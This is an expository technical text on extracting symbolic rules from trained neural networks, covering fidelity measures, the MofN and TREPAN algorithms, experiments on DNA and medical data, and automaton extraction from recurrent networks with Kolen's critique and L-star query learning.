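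The fuzzy measure reflects the worst case, and the probabilistic measure reflects how often the rule fails. For our neuron with three inputs, "Y if and only if X₁" is completely false at (0, 1, 1), so its fuzzy fidelity is 0, however rare that pattern is. Its probabilistic fidelity is 0.875 if all patterns are equally likely. An engineer who needs a rule that a safety system must never break would care about the fuzzy measure, but it cannot distinguish a rule with one exception from a rule that is nearly always wrong. With on/off truth values and a single sentence that has to be fully true, the fuzzy measure can only be 0 or 1.

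Many networks output a probability, which can be compared directly with the probability from the explanation. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* uses the average squared difference between the two. With a cut-off of 0.5, probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 give different answers, but their squared difference is only 0.0004. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.51 give the same answer, but their squared difference is 0.23. Smaller values are better. *ExplainReduce* (2025) calls a similar quantity "fidelity" and acknowledges that it is somewhat paradoxical for lower fidelity to be better.

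### Fidelity against accuracy

None of these measures involves the correct answers. A set of rules can match a bad network perfectly, and it will then be just as bad. In 1995 Andrews and colleagues proposed judging extracted rules by four criteria: fidelity, accuracy, consistency (whether rules from different training runs classify examples the same way) and comprehensibility. Their framework, known as FACC, became the standard one. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, argued that its first two criteria conflict:

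1. The network gives a wrong answer on some example.
2. The rules give one answer on that example.
3. If this is the network's answer, the rules lose accuracy. If it is the correct answer, they lose fidelity.
4. So unless the network makes no mistakes, no set of rules can have both perfect fidelity and perfect accuracy.

Zhou's proposal also assumes that people extract rules for two different purposes. Some want an accurate system that they can understand, and use the network only as a tool for building it. Zhou calls this rule extraction *using* neural networks. The rules will replace the network, so they need not reproduce its mistakes, and fidelity should not be a criterion. Others want to know how a particular network works, which Zhou calls rule extraction *for* neural networks. These rules should reproduce the network's mistakes too, so accuracy should not be a criterion. Zhou concludes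 that FACC should become two frameworks, ACC for the first purpose and FCC for the second.

Bewley agrees and sees no coherent compromise between the two. If the network stays in use, Bewley considers rules that are more accurate than the network "an actively bad result", because they can hide its weaknesses. Zhou lists several studies in which the extracted rules were more accurate on new examples than the networks they came from.

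How far can fidelity and accuracy come apart? Take a task with two possible answers, a network with an accuracy of 0.90 and rules with a fidelity of 0.95. Out of 100 examples, the network is right on 90, and the rules disagree with it on 5. With only two answers, each disagreement either corrects a mistake or introduces one. If k of the five disagreements correct mistakes, the number of examples that the rules get right is

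90 + k − (5 − k) = 85 + 2k

The rules have an accuracy of 0.85 if all five disagreements introduce mistakes, and 0.95 if all five correct mistakes. With a larger test set, the accuracy can come close to any value in between. In general, the rules' accuracy differs from the network's by at most 1 − fidelity, however many possible answers there are.

Fidelity and accuracy therefore conflict only on the examples that the network gets wrong, here 10 out of 100. On the other 90, any change that brings the rules into line with the network also makes them more accurate. Fidelity can therefore be a good target during extraction even for someone who ultimately cares only about accuracy. Johansson and colleagues suggest that it might even be a better target than the original labels, because a well-trained network has smoothed out irregularities in the data. They cite experiments in which trees extracted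 from networks often beat trees trained directly on the data. Zhou's point still holds for the final evaluation, because whether the rules are good enough to replace the network depends on their accuracy.

A difference of 0.05 can also be larger than the network's whole advantage over a simpler method. If a simple method trained on the labels has an accuracy of 0.87, rules with a fidelity of 0.95 to our network may do worse than that method. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) found something similar for networks that predict numbers. Simple models that imitated a network could match it closely and still miss what made it better than simpler methods, and in several cases they did worse than linear functions fitted directly to the data.

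Accuracy, in turn, is weak evidence of fidelity. The enzyme network was 76.4% accurate and the tree extracted from it 71.8%. With two possible answers, these figures are consistent with any fidelity from 48.2%, if the network and the tree never make the same mistake, to 95.4%, if the tree repeats all the network's mistakes and adds some of its own. A large gap in accuracy proves that the rules and the network often disagree, so *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* reasonably uses the gap as an extra test. But a small gap is weak evidence that they agree, since two classifiers that are both 90% accurate can still disagree on a fifth of all examples.

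## Extracting rules from weights and internal units

A fidelity score is useful only once there are rules to score. To find them, one can either take the network apart and read its weights, or leave it closed and study its answers. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and Critique of Techniques for Extracting Rules from Trained Artificial Neural Networks*, classified extraction methods by this choice:

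- A decompositional method finds rules for individual hidden and output neurons from their weights, then combines them into rules for the whole network.
- A pedagogical method uses only the network's answers to inputs.
- An eclectic method does some of both, for example by learning rules from the answers while using the weights to decide which inputs to concentrate on.

*Truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998) added a fourth class, compositional methods, for networks with loops. These methods group similar patterns of activity across all the hidden neurons and treat each group as one state of an automaton.

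Andrews and colleagues use the term "translucency" for the degree to which a method looks inside the network. They also compare methods by expressive power (the forms of rule they can produce) and by rule quality, which covers the four FACC criteria. A method can do well on one criterion and badly on another. For example, the earliest decompositional methods could in principle describe a neuron perfectly, but often with far too many rules to read.

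### Searching for sufficient sets of inputs

The subset method, as Towell and Shavlik call it, examines one neuron at a time for the smallest sets of inputs that turn it on regardless of the other inputs. Each set becomes a conjunctive rule. Fu (1991), in *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets*, implemented this method in an algorithm called KT and tried it on a network that detects wind shear from infrared sensors. The method assumes that every neuron is almost fully on or almost fully off, so that each connection carries either its whole weight or nothing.

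Suppose a neuron Y has a bias of −5.95 and five on/off inputs:

| Input | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Y turns on when the weights of its active inputs add up to at least 5.95. All the weights are positive, so the worst case for any set of inputs is that all the others are off. No single input is enough. Among the ten pairs, A and B (6.1) and A and C (6.0) are enough, while B and C fall just short at 5.9. We can skip any larger set that contains a successful pair. That leaves five sets of three, of which B, C and D (6.3) and B, C and E (6.2) are enough. Every set of four or five inputs contains one of the sets already found, so the search ends with four rules:

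*Y if A and B.*

*Y if A and C.*

*Y if B and C and D.*

*Y if B and C and E.*

Under the closed-world assumption, these rules match the neuron exactly. KT also searches for disconfirming rules, which give the conditions under which the neuron is off. One is "not Y if not A and not B", because the other three inputs add up to at most 3.6. The neuron has four such rules, which together with the four above determine Y for every input, even without the closed-world assumption.

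Negative weights make the search longer. If we add an input F with a weight of −1, then in the worst case, when F is on, A and B give a total of only 5.1. The rule then needs either the extra condition "not F" or a third positive input such as C.

The main difficulty is the number of input subsets to check. Five inputs have only 32 subsets, but 228 inputs, the number in one of Towell and Shavlik's networks, have about 4 × 10⁶⁸. In 1988, Kazumi Saito and Ryohei Nakano used a subset method on a medical network and allowed at most four conditions per rule. They still got more than 400 rules for just one of the network's 23 outputs. With 228 inputs, the same limit would leave about 112 million subsets to check, and the method would miss every rule that needs more than four conditions.

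Skipping some sets can shorten the search, but it doesn't shorten the list of rules. An exact list of conjunctive rules has to include every minimal sufficient set, and some neurons, such as the 10-of-20 neuron described earlier, have far too many. Fu (1994) proved in *Rule generation from neural networks* that his algorithm is sound, but a list of sound rules can still be too long to use. Towell and Shavlik's version, SUBSET, stops after finding a fixed number of rules for each neuron, so its rules no longer match the network exactly.

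### The MofN algorithm

Towell and Shavlik noticed that SUBSET's long lists were often M-of-N rules written out in full. Their MofN algorithm looks for such rules directly, by treating inputs with similar weights as interchangeable. It has six steps:

1. For each hidden and output neuron, group the incoming connections by weight. Start with every connection in its own group and keep joining the two closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other.
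2. Replace each weight with the average of its group.
3. Drop the groups that do not affect whether the neuron is on or off.
4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the biases, using an activation function close to a step.
5. Write each neuron as a rule that compares a weighted count of true conditions with a threshold.
6. Where possible, rewrite that rule without weights.

Shavlik (1992), in *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, gives an example of the third step. A neuron turns on when its total input reaches 11. After averaging, three of its inputs have a weight of 6.1 and four have a weight of 1.1. If at most one of the three strong inputs is on, the total is at most 6.1 + 4.4 = 10.5, and the neuron stays off. If at least two are on, the total is at least 12.2, and the neuron turns on. The weak inputs never change the result, so the algorithm drops them and produces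 a 2-of-3 rule over the strong inputs.

Few cases are this clear, so the algorithm also uses a less strict test. It runs the training examples through the network with one group switched off, and drops the group if it isn't needed for any example. This also removes groups that matter only for inputs missing from the training data.

The last step can turn one weighted rule into several plain ones. Suppose each true condition in {B, C, D, E} counts 5.1, each one in {X, Y, Z} counts 3.5, and A holds if the total is above 10. This is equivalent to three rules:

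*A if 2 of {B, C, D, E}.*

*A if 1 of {B, C, D, E} and 2 of {X, Y, Z}.*

*A if X and Y and Z.*

They would become 6 + 12 + 1 = 19 conjunctive rules. The algorithm keeps a weighted rule if expressing it without weights would take more than five rules.

MofN's running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of connections per neuron, while that of a full subset search grows exponentially. However, the averaging that makes MofN faster can change what the neuron does.

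### An error from averaging

Applied to the neuron Y from the subset search, the algorithm puts A, B and C in one group with an average weight of 3.0, and D and E in another with an average of 0.35. Two strong inputs now give 6.0, which is enough. One strong input with both weak ones gives 3.7, which is not. The weak group no longer makes a difference, so the algorithm drops it and returns

*Y if 2 of {A, B, C}.*

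This rule is wrong when B and C are on and the other three inputs are off. The original total for that pattern is 5.9, so the neuron is off, but the rule turns Y on. The rule and the neuron agree on the other 31 patterns, so the rule's fidelity is about 0.97.

Retraining the bias cannot fix this. After averaging, B and C have the same total weight as A and B, so any bias that turns the neuron off for one pair also turns it off for the other. A bias a little below −6 would give the rule "3 of {A, B, C}", which is wrong on 11 patterns. Averaging also hides the effect of D and E. In the original neuron, adding either one to B and C is enough to cross the threshold.

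Small changes to the weights can add up in larger groups. Suppose a group has 40 inputs, half with weights 0.1 above the average and half with weights 0.1 below it. When only the inputs with the higher weights are on, averaging lowers the total by 2. Towell and Shavlik accept such errors. They argue that the only way to control how rules will differ from a reasonably complex network is to copy each neuron and its connections exactly, which makes the rules no easier to read than the network.

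### Promoters and splice junctions

Towell and Shavlik tested the algorithm in the early 1990s on two problems from molecular biology. Both use short strands of DNA, written as strings of the letters A, G, T and C. One problem is to recognize promoters, which are sites where a protein attaches to the DNA to start reading a gene. The promoter data consist of 53 strands with a promoter and 53 without, each 57 letters long. Each position has four input neurons, one per letter, which gives the 228 inputs.

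The starting rules came from the biological literature. They require two binding sites, about 10 and 35 positions before the start of the gene, and a suitable "conformation", or twist, of the strand. No strand in the data satisfies all these conditions, so the rules always give the answer "no", which is right half the time. KBANN turns the rules into a network that initially gives the same answers, and training then corrects it.

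Shavlik reports how well such networks did on the promoter data when each strand in turn was held out of the training set and used as the test:

| Method | Errors on 106 strands | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Network built by KBANN | 4 | 96.2% |
| Ordinary network | 8 | 92.5% |
| A biologist's purpose-built method | 12 | 88.7% |
| Nearest neighbour (the most similar known strands) | 13 | 87.7% |
| ID3 (a decision tree learned from the data) | 19 | 82.1% |

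*A Recap of Early Work on Theory and Knowledge Refinement* (Mooney and Shavlik, 2021) correctly describes the result as a halving of the error rate, but the two networks' error counts differ by only four strands. The benefit KBANN gets from its starting rules also depends on what is wrong with them. In further experiments, the rules helped until superfluous conditions had made them about 50% longer, but deleting a quarter of the correct conditions cancelled the benefit.

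The second problem is to find splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts superfluous stretches out of a gene's message. Towell and Shavlik used 1,000 strands of 60 letters, each classed as the start of a superfluous stretch, the end of one, or neither. The 21 starting rules came from biology textbooks and classified 61% of the strands correctly.

To test the extracted rules, they split each dataset into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated the procedure ten times. They compared MofN with SUBSET and with three methods that don't use a network. EITHER edits the starting rules directly, C4.5 learns decision trees from the data alone and converts them into rules, and LINUS gives C4.5 the conclusions of the starting rules as extra inputs.

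On promoters, the MofN rules were significantly more accurate than the rules from all four other methods, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from the network's. On splice junctions, the MofN rules, the network, C4.5 and LINUS did not differ significantly in accuracy, and only SUBSET was clearly worse. EITHER was left out of this second comparison because it cannot handle negations in the starting rules. C4.5 would have been the simpler choice for someone who only wanted accurate rules for splice junctions.

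They also measured fidelity, on the training examples:

| Problem and method | Overall agreement | Where the network was right | Where the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters, SUBSET | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Promoters, MofN | 99% | 98% | 10% |
| Splice junctions, SUBSET | 86% | 87% | 38% |
| Splice junctions, MofN | 93% | 95% | 31% |

The figure of 99% must be slightly too high, since an average of 98% and 10% cannot exceed 98%. The promoter problem has only two answers, so the rules are right whenever they disagree with a mistaken network. The last column therefore shows that the MofN rules corrected about nine out of ten of the network's mistakes, although there were few to correct. This helps someone who wants to replace the network with rules, but the rules reveal little about why the network goes wrong. These figures come from the examples that MofN used to decide which groups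 to drop, so fidelity on new strands may be lower.

Towell and Shavlik think the rules can correct the network because extraction removes overfitting, which is the network's fit to details of the training examples that do not carry over to new ones. In an earlier version of the experiment, the MofN rules outperformed the network on both problems. When Towell and Shavlik changed the training to reduce overfitting, the networks improved, the rules performed about as well as before, and the rules' advantage on promoters disappeared.

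### What the promoter rules look like

SUBSET extracted 322 promoter rules with 1,582 conditions in total. Towell and Shavlik print a set of only nine MofN rules, extracted from a network with about 3,000 connections. One of them identifies the binding site near position −35 if at least three of five particular letters are in place, whereas the starting rules required a perfect match. None of the conformation rules remain. EITHER dropped them too, which suggests that they were unhelpful for these data rather than lost because of how MofN works.

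The nine rules are not easy to read, however. Five still contain weights, because rewriting them without weights would have taken too many rules. A typical one adds 3.8 for each match with one pattern and 3.0 for each match with another, subtracts 3.0 for each match with a third, and compares the total with 10. Towell and Shavlik call the rules "somewhat murky", though they point out that biologists already use similar tables of weights.

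Training the network may also account for less of the improvement than these results suggest. In *On the Informativeness of the DNA Promoter Sequences Domain Theory* (1995), Ortega removed the conformation condition from the original handwritten rules and counted each remaining pattern as a match if no more than two of its letters were wrong. Without any training, these rules classified 99 of the 106 strands correctly, or 93.4%. Ortega chose the limit of two by looking at the same 106 strands, but choosing the limit from 85 strands and testing on the other 21 still gave an average accuracy of 92.5%. The idea of dropping the conformation condition came partly from the earlier KBANN work, so training had contributed something. But most of the improvement over the starting rules seems to come from allowing M-of-N rules.

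Shavlik writes that MofN works well only on networks built from rules, because it needs weights that fall into a few groups, and the weights of ordinary networks usually do not. In 1994 Alexander and Mozer proposed a method for conventional networks that compares each neuron's weights with templates for symbolic expressions. Odense has since extracted M-of-N rules from deep networks layer by layer.

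### What M-of-N rules can and cannot express

An M-of-N rule works like a neuron with equal weights, so step 2 of the algorithm brings a neuron closer to a readable rule by making the weights within each group equal. Some problems also depend only on how many conditions are met. For example, Towell and Shavlik suggest that a promoter works if enough chemical bonds form between the DNA and the protein, whichever bonds they are.

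As noted earlier, no single M-of-N rule can express "exactly one of A and B", also called XOR. When B is off, turning A on has to turn the conclusion on. When B is on, turning A on has to turn the conclusion off. But if A is among the conditions, turning it on can only raise the count, and if "not A" is, turning A on can only lower it. If both are, the count stays the same. No choice of M gets around this. Two M-of-N conditions joined together are enough:

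*Y if 1 of {A, B} and not 2 of {A, B}.*

MONK-2, one of the robot problems mentioned earlier, needs the same technique on a larger scale. A robot belongs to the class if exactly two of six conditions hold. Expressing this takes 15 conjunctive rules with six conditions each, but only one rule with M-of-N conditions, "2 of the six and not 3 of the six". MofN recovered the correct rules whenever it learned the problem.

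In general, an M-of-N rule replaces

C(N, M) = N! / (M! (N − M)!)

conjunctive rules with M conditions each. The saving is greatest when M is about half of N:

| M-of-N rule | Conjunctive rules | Conditions in each |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5-of-9 | 126 | 5 |
| 10-of-20 | 184,756 | 10 |
| 37-of-106 | about 4.9 × 10²⁸ | 37 |

Odense questions how readable the 37-of-106 rule is, but the rule still has some uses. A person can apply it by counting the conditions that hold, and a specialist can read the 106 conditions and notice one that doesn't belong, provided that the conditions have clear meanings. If they are hidden neurons, each one needs its own explanation.

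The rule is much worse at explaining a particular decision. Suppose 60 of the 106 conditions hold. Any 37 of them are enough for the conclusion, so there are about 2.3 × 10¹⁶ smallest explanations, all equally good. No single condition made the difference, since the conclusion would still follow if any 23 of the 60 were false.

People can understand a small M-of-N rule without seeing every combination written out. For example, psychiatrists diagnose major depression partly by checking whether a patient has at least five of nine listed symptoms, and they don't need a list of the 126 possible combinations of five.

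## Extracting rules by questioning the network

The MofN algorithm needs access to every weight, and it works well only if the weights fall into a few groups. Pedagogical methods avoid both requirements because they use only the network's outputs for given inputs. They treat the network as an oracle, which means that whatever it outputs for an input counts as the correct answer. Extraction then becomes an ordinary learning problem of finding rules that reproduce those outputs.

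This problem is easier than most in one respect, because the program can get as many labelled examples as it needs. A hospital has records of only so many patients, but a network will classify any input, including made-up ones.

### TREPAN

TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik described in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995), uses this freedom to grow a decision tree. Ordinary tree-learning programs run short of examples. With 303 patients, a tree that has asked four yes-or-no questions has on average 19 patients left on each branch, which is too few to choose the next question well. TREPAN makes up the shortfall with invented inputs:

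1. Run the training examples through the network and replace their labels with the network's answers. Start with a tree that is a single leaf.
2. Pick the leaf where a new test could improve fidelity the most. The score is the share of inputs that reach the leaf, multiplied by the share of those that the tree gets wrong. A leaf with 40% of the inputs and a fidelity of 0.9 scores 0.04, so it comes before a leaf with 5% of the inputs and a fidelity of 0.5, which scores 0.025.
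3. Invent inputs that reach this leaf until there are at least 1,000, including the training examples. Draw each feature's value at random according to how common it is in the training data, but respect the tests on the path to the leaf. The network labels the new inputs.
4. Find the single condition that best separates the network's answers, then try to improve it by building an M-of-N test. Each step adds a condition and either keeps M or raises it by 1, so 2-of-{A, B} can become 2-of-{A, B, C} or 3-of-{A, B, C}.
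5. Invent more inputs for each new branch. If the network almost certainly gives the same answer to at least 95% of the inputs there, the branch stays a leaf. About 59 identical answers in a row are enough, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.
6. Repeat from step 2 until no leaf needs expanding or the tree has 15 tests.

TREPAN also limits how often the M-of-N tests on a path can reuse a feature. Without this limit, generating an input that passes every test on the path could be as hard as determining whether a logical formula can be true.

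Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four problems: diagnosing heart disease, recognizing promoters (in a larger collection than the earlier 106 strands), finding stretches of DNA that code for proteins, and predicting US Congress members' party from their votes. The comparison below is with C4.5, which learns its trees from the data alone. All accuracy and fidelity figures are for held-out examples.

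| Problem | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests, C4.5 | Tests, TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

The TREPAN trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four problems, and the difference was statistically significant on all but promoters. They also had fewer tests, although an M-of-N test takes longer to read than a single condition. Measured by number of conditions, the TREPAN trees were much smaller for protein coding (36 against 155) and slightly or moderately larger for the other three problems.

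The trees differ in how well they reproduce their networks' mistakes. On promoters, the tree disagrees with the network on 14.3% of strands but is only 3 percentage points less accurate. Because there are only two possible answers, one of them must be right whenever they disagree, which means the network alone is right on about 8.7% of strands and the tree alone on about 5.7%. The network is wrong on 9.4% of strands, so the tree corrects about 60% of its mistakes. For heart disease, the figure is only 10%. A doctor could therefore use the heart-disease tree to find where the network goes wrong, but a biologist could not rely on the promoter tree for this.

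### Inputs that nobody has observed

TREPAN chooses its tests partly by using generated inputs, which follow a different distribution from the real ones because it draws each feature separately. This preserves how common each value is, but not which values occur together.

Suppose two features, A and B, are each on in half of all records and always have the same value. If inputs are generated by drawing each feature independently, A and B differ in half of them. A tree that matches the network whenever A and B are equal, and never when they differ, has a fidelity of 1 on real records and 0.5 on generated inputs. A method that scored trees on generated inputs would prefer a tree that matches the network 90% of the time on both, although that tree describes the network less accurately on real records. The fidelity on generated inputs matters if unusual records could turn up later, for example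 because a sensor fails or someone tampers with the data.

Craven and Shavlik avoid part of this problem by measuring fidelity on real examples, so the figures in the table describe the networks' behaviour on ordinary cases. Someone who has the network but not its training data cannot measure fidelity this way.

### Evolving rules that imitate a network

In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) tested extraction with and without the original data. Their method evolves a list of rules instead of growing a tree. Each rule has one or more conditions and, when all of them hold, casts a weighted vote for a class. A condition compares a feature with a constant or with another feature, possibly after multiplying it by a number or raising it to a power. The class with the largest total weight wins, and a default rule applies if no other rule does.

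The program starts with 100 rule sets and runs for 200 generations. In each generation, it combines pairs of rule sets, for example by joining the first rules of one to the last rules of the other. It also makes random changes to conditions, rules and whole sets, discarding any change that produces a contradiction (such as "age below 20 and age above 30") or a redundant condition. Rule sets survive according to their fidelity, which is how often they agree with the network on the data used for evolution.

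A second version of the program also rewards rule sets with few conditions. It scores the two goals separately and favours rule sets that no other set beats on one goal without doing worse on the other.

The networks had two hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons and classified medical data on breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. Kodavanti and colleagues trained each network only on the "middle" of the data, meaning cases without extreme values, and kept the remaining "tails" for testing. They repeated this with 80%, 90% and 95% of the data in the middle.

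Although evolution rewards agreement with the network, the published results give accuracy on the true labels and no fidelity on test cases. As with the enzyme network, though, the two accuracies limit what the fidelity can be. For the 80% split, without the reward for short rule sets, the limits are:

| Data | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Possible fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, middle | 100.0% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
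| Breast cancer, tails | 75.9% | 90.9% | 66.8% to 85.0% |
| Heart disease, middle | 88.8% | 90.0% | 78.8% to 98.8% |
| Heart disease, tails | 77.7% | 82.9% | 60.6% to 94.8% |
| Diabetes, middle | 74.9% | 72.0% | 46.9% to 97.1% |
| Diabetes, tails | 69.2% | 70.0% | 39.2% to 99.2% |

Only the first row gives an exact figure, because that network makes no mistakes. The ranges for diabetes are so wide that the rules could describe the network extremely well or too poorly to be useful.

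On the tails, the rules were more accurate than the network in seven of nine comparisons. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the rules capture general principles and ignore noise. This is a good reason to use the rules instead of the network, but such rules can hide the network's weaknesses, as Bewley warned. The breast-cancer network is wrong on 24.1% of the tail cases and the rules on 9.1%, so the rules reproduce at most 38% of the network's mistakes.

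Rewarding short rule sets made them far shorter. For the 80% split, the average number of conditions fell from 38.6 to 1.5 for breast cancer, from 132.4 to 7.0 for heart disease and from 102.9 to 5.8 for diabetes, while accuracy on the middle cases changed by less than one percentage point. These rule sets are shorter than ones evolved directly on the true labels in only six of nine comparisons, although Kodavanti and colleagues write that they are consistently shorter. The breast-cancer rules still match the network on 94.7% of middle cases, a high rate for one or two conditions. Some of that agreement may be due to chance, since the default rule alone would often match the network if most middle cases are benign. The paper does not report what proportion are benign.

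In the last experiment, Kodavanti and colleagues treated the original data as unavailable. They drew each feature's value at random between its minimum and maximum and used the network to label the results. Accuracy on the middle cases fell in all nine comparisons, by 0.7 to 7.5 percentage points. For breast cancer with the 80% split, where accuracy on the middle cases equals fidelity, it fell from 94.7% to 92.7%.

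The network behaves erratically where it had little training data, and rules evolved on random inputs have to reproduce this behaviour too. The breast-cancer features include the radius and area of cell nuclei, so drawing them separately produces nuclei with a small radius and a huge area. The network also classifies these impossible nuclei, and the rules then use some of their few conditions to match those classifications.

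### From recurrent networks to automata

Trees and rule lists suit inputs with a fixed number of features, but a recurrent network reads a string of any length, one symbol at a time. The current state and the symbol being read determine the next state, and the state after the last symbol determines whether the network accepts the string.

A finite automaton works in a similar way, but it has a finite number of states. For example, an automaton that accepts strings of 0s and 1s without three 0s in a row needs four states. Three record whether the string so far ends in zero, one or two 0s. The automaton enters the fourth after three 0s in a row and never leaves it. One can write an automaton as a knowledge base with a rule for each transition, such as "if the string ends in one 0 and the next symbol is 0, then it ends in two 0s".

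Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a network on this language, noticed that its states formed clusters, and guessed that each cluster corresponded to a state of an automaton. To find the automaton, they divided the range of each neuron into q equal intervals, which gives qᴺ cells for N neurons. The search begins at the network's initial state and tries every symbol. Whenever the network enters a new cell, that cell becomes a new automaton state, and the first network state to enter it represents the whole cell. The search ends when it finds no new cells, and a standard algorithm then merges automaton states that behave identically.

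The extracted automaton depends on q. Omlin and Giles extracted three different automata from one network, using q = 3, 6 and 8. All three classified every training string correctly, but only the one from q = 3 was the automaton that had generated the strings. They recommend choosing the smallest q whose automaton fits all the training strings.

They tested this advice on networks with eight neurons and a language defined by a random ten-state automaton. After training on 1,000 strings, the networks misclassified 4.61% of random strings of length 100, while the recommended automata misclassified only 0.02%. After training on 300 strings, the networks misclassified 26.23% and the automata 12.00%. Small errors in a network's state can build up over a long string, whereas an automaton is always in exactly one of its states. With 1,000 training strings, the networks and automata must disagree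 on at least 4.59% of the test strings, so the extracted rules again describe the intended language better than they describe the network.

### Kolen's objection

Because the number of cells is finite, the search always returns an automaton, whether or not the network works like one. John Kolen argued in the 1990s that the division into cells can therefore create the automaton that researchers believe they have found.

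In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen starts from the definition of a state in automata theory. Two situations are the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. Cells group network states by how close together they are, which is a different thing. One of Kolen's examples is a system that doubles a number at each step and drops the whole part. Let the output be A below 0.5 and B otherwise, and start at 0.30 and 0.31:

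| Start | Successive values | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30, 0.60, 0.20, 0.40, 0.80, 0.60, 0.20 | A B A A B B A |
| 0.31 | 0.31, 0.62, 0.24, 0.48, 0.96, 0.92, 0.84 | A B A A B B B |

The first six outputs are the same and the seventh differs. Smaller cells only delay the split, because the gap doubles at every step. Kolen found the same behaviour in a recurrent network with three neurons. He started the network from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh update, the resulting states no longer all gave the same output, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region the network visits. Such a network fails Odense's test for an exact division, which requires states in the same cell to still share a cell after an update.

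The second argument in *Fool's Gold* is about a point moving around a circle at constant speed. An observer who records only whether the point is on the left (l) or the right (r) gets runs of l's and r's whose lengths differ by at most one. Describing the sequences produced at many different speeds requires a grammar that can match one count against another, which no finite automaton can do. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, the sequences require a still more powerful grammar. The point moves the same way in both cases, so the apparent complexity comes from the observer's choice of regions.

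A third argument is that clusters can line up with a grammar even when the network has learned nothing. In *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space* (1994), Kolen gave strings from the Reber grammar, a small artificial language that psychologists use in learning experiments, to untrained two-neuron networks with random weights. The networks' states still formed clusters, grouped by the last two symbols, because each update squeezes all network states into a smaller region that depends on the latest symbol. The last two symbols also determine the grammar's state, so the clusters line up with the grammar.

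Kolen accepts that this objection doesn't matter to an engineer who wants an automaton and will throw the network away. Checking the automaton against training strings, as Omlin and Giles do, also gives some protection, because an automaton that reflected only the most recent symbols would fail on most languages. The objection is stronger against anyone who treats clusters as evidence of how a network works.

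### Query learning with counterexamples

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) defines the automaton's states by the network's answers instead of by position. It uses L-star, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L-star learns an automaton by asking a teacher whether given strings belong to the language and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the proposed automaton is wrong, the teacher must supply a counterexample, a string that the automaton misclassifies.

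L-star keeps a table of strings and possible continuations. For the language without three 0s in a row, the table could end up like this:

| String so far | Accepted as it is? | Accepted after adding 0? | Accepted after adding 00? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | yes | yes |
| 0 | yes | yes | no |
| 00 | yes | no | no |
| 000 | no | no | no |

Each distinct row becomes a state. The string "1" has the same row as the empty string, so reading a 1 in the start state leads back to that state. This follows the definition of a state that Kolen used, except that the table contains only some of the possible continuations.

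The first kind of question is easy to answer by running the trained network on the string. The second kind is harder because there are infinitely many strings to check. Weiss and colleagues divide the network's states into cells, but only to look for counterexamples. They begin with a single cell and follow the proposed automaton and the cells side by side. If two strings end in the same cell but in different states of the automaton, there is a continuation after which the automaton accepts one string and rejects the other. They run the network on both extended strings. If the automaton is wrong about either, they have a counterexample. Otherwise, the cell was too coarse, and they split it.

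Any two states in the final automaton differ on some string that the network also treats differently, so a bad division into cells cannot add states. This answers Kolen's complaint that the observer's choice of regions can create complexity. The automaton may still have too few states, because the search can end before finding every difference. Weiss and colleagues do not guarantee that the automaton and the network are equivalent. In 54 trials with small random languages, they recovered exactly the intended language 36 times, and once the method wrongly stopped at an automaton with two states.

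Their most telling experiment uses a language that no finite automaton can recognize, strings of letters and balanced parentheses. They trained two common kinds of recurrent network, a GRU and an LSTM, on about 44,600 strings with up to 11 levels of nesting, and both classified all of these strings correctly. They then ran L-star for 400 seconds, searching for counterexamples either with their own method or by trying random strings:

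| Network | Fidelity, own method | Fidelity, random strings | Levels of nesting, own method | Levels of nesting, random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 99.98% | 87.12% | 8 | 2 |
| LSTM | 99.98% | 94.19% | 8 | 3 |

With each counterexample, the automaton could handle one more level of nesting. The fidelity figures are for the training strings, and they would be lower for strings nested deeply enough, since any finite automaton can track only a limited depth. In a longer version of the paper with the same title, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022) point out that some recurrent networks can count, so a finite automaton may be the wrong kind of description for them.

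For the GRU, one of the last counterexamples was an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepts, despite its perfect accuracy on 44,600 strings. Another network, which recognizes simple email addresses, was 100% accurate on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that this network wrongly accepts "25.net", while random testing found nothing in 400 seconds. The extraction itself failed, however. The last automaton that L-star proposed had 134 states and was hardly better than guessing on the training strings, probably because the network had learned something far more complicated than the rule for email addresses.

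Dividing every neuron's range in advance, as Omlin and Giles do, works poorly on networks of this size. With 50 state values, even two intervals per value give 2⁵⁰ cells. When Weiss and colleagues tried it on networks trained on ten-state languages, it did not finish within 1,000 seconds, and the partial automata often had over 60,000 states. Their own method usually returned an automaton with 10 or 11 states within 30 seconds.

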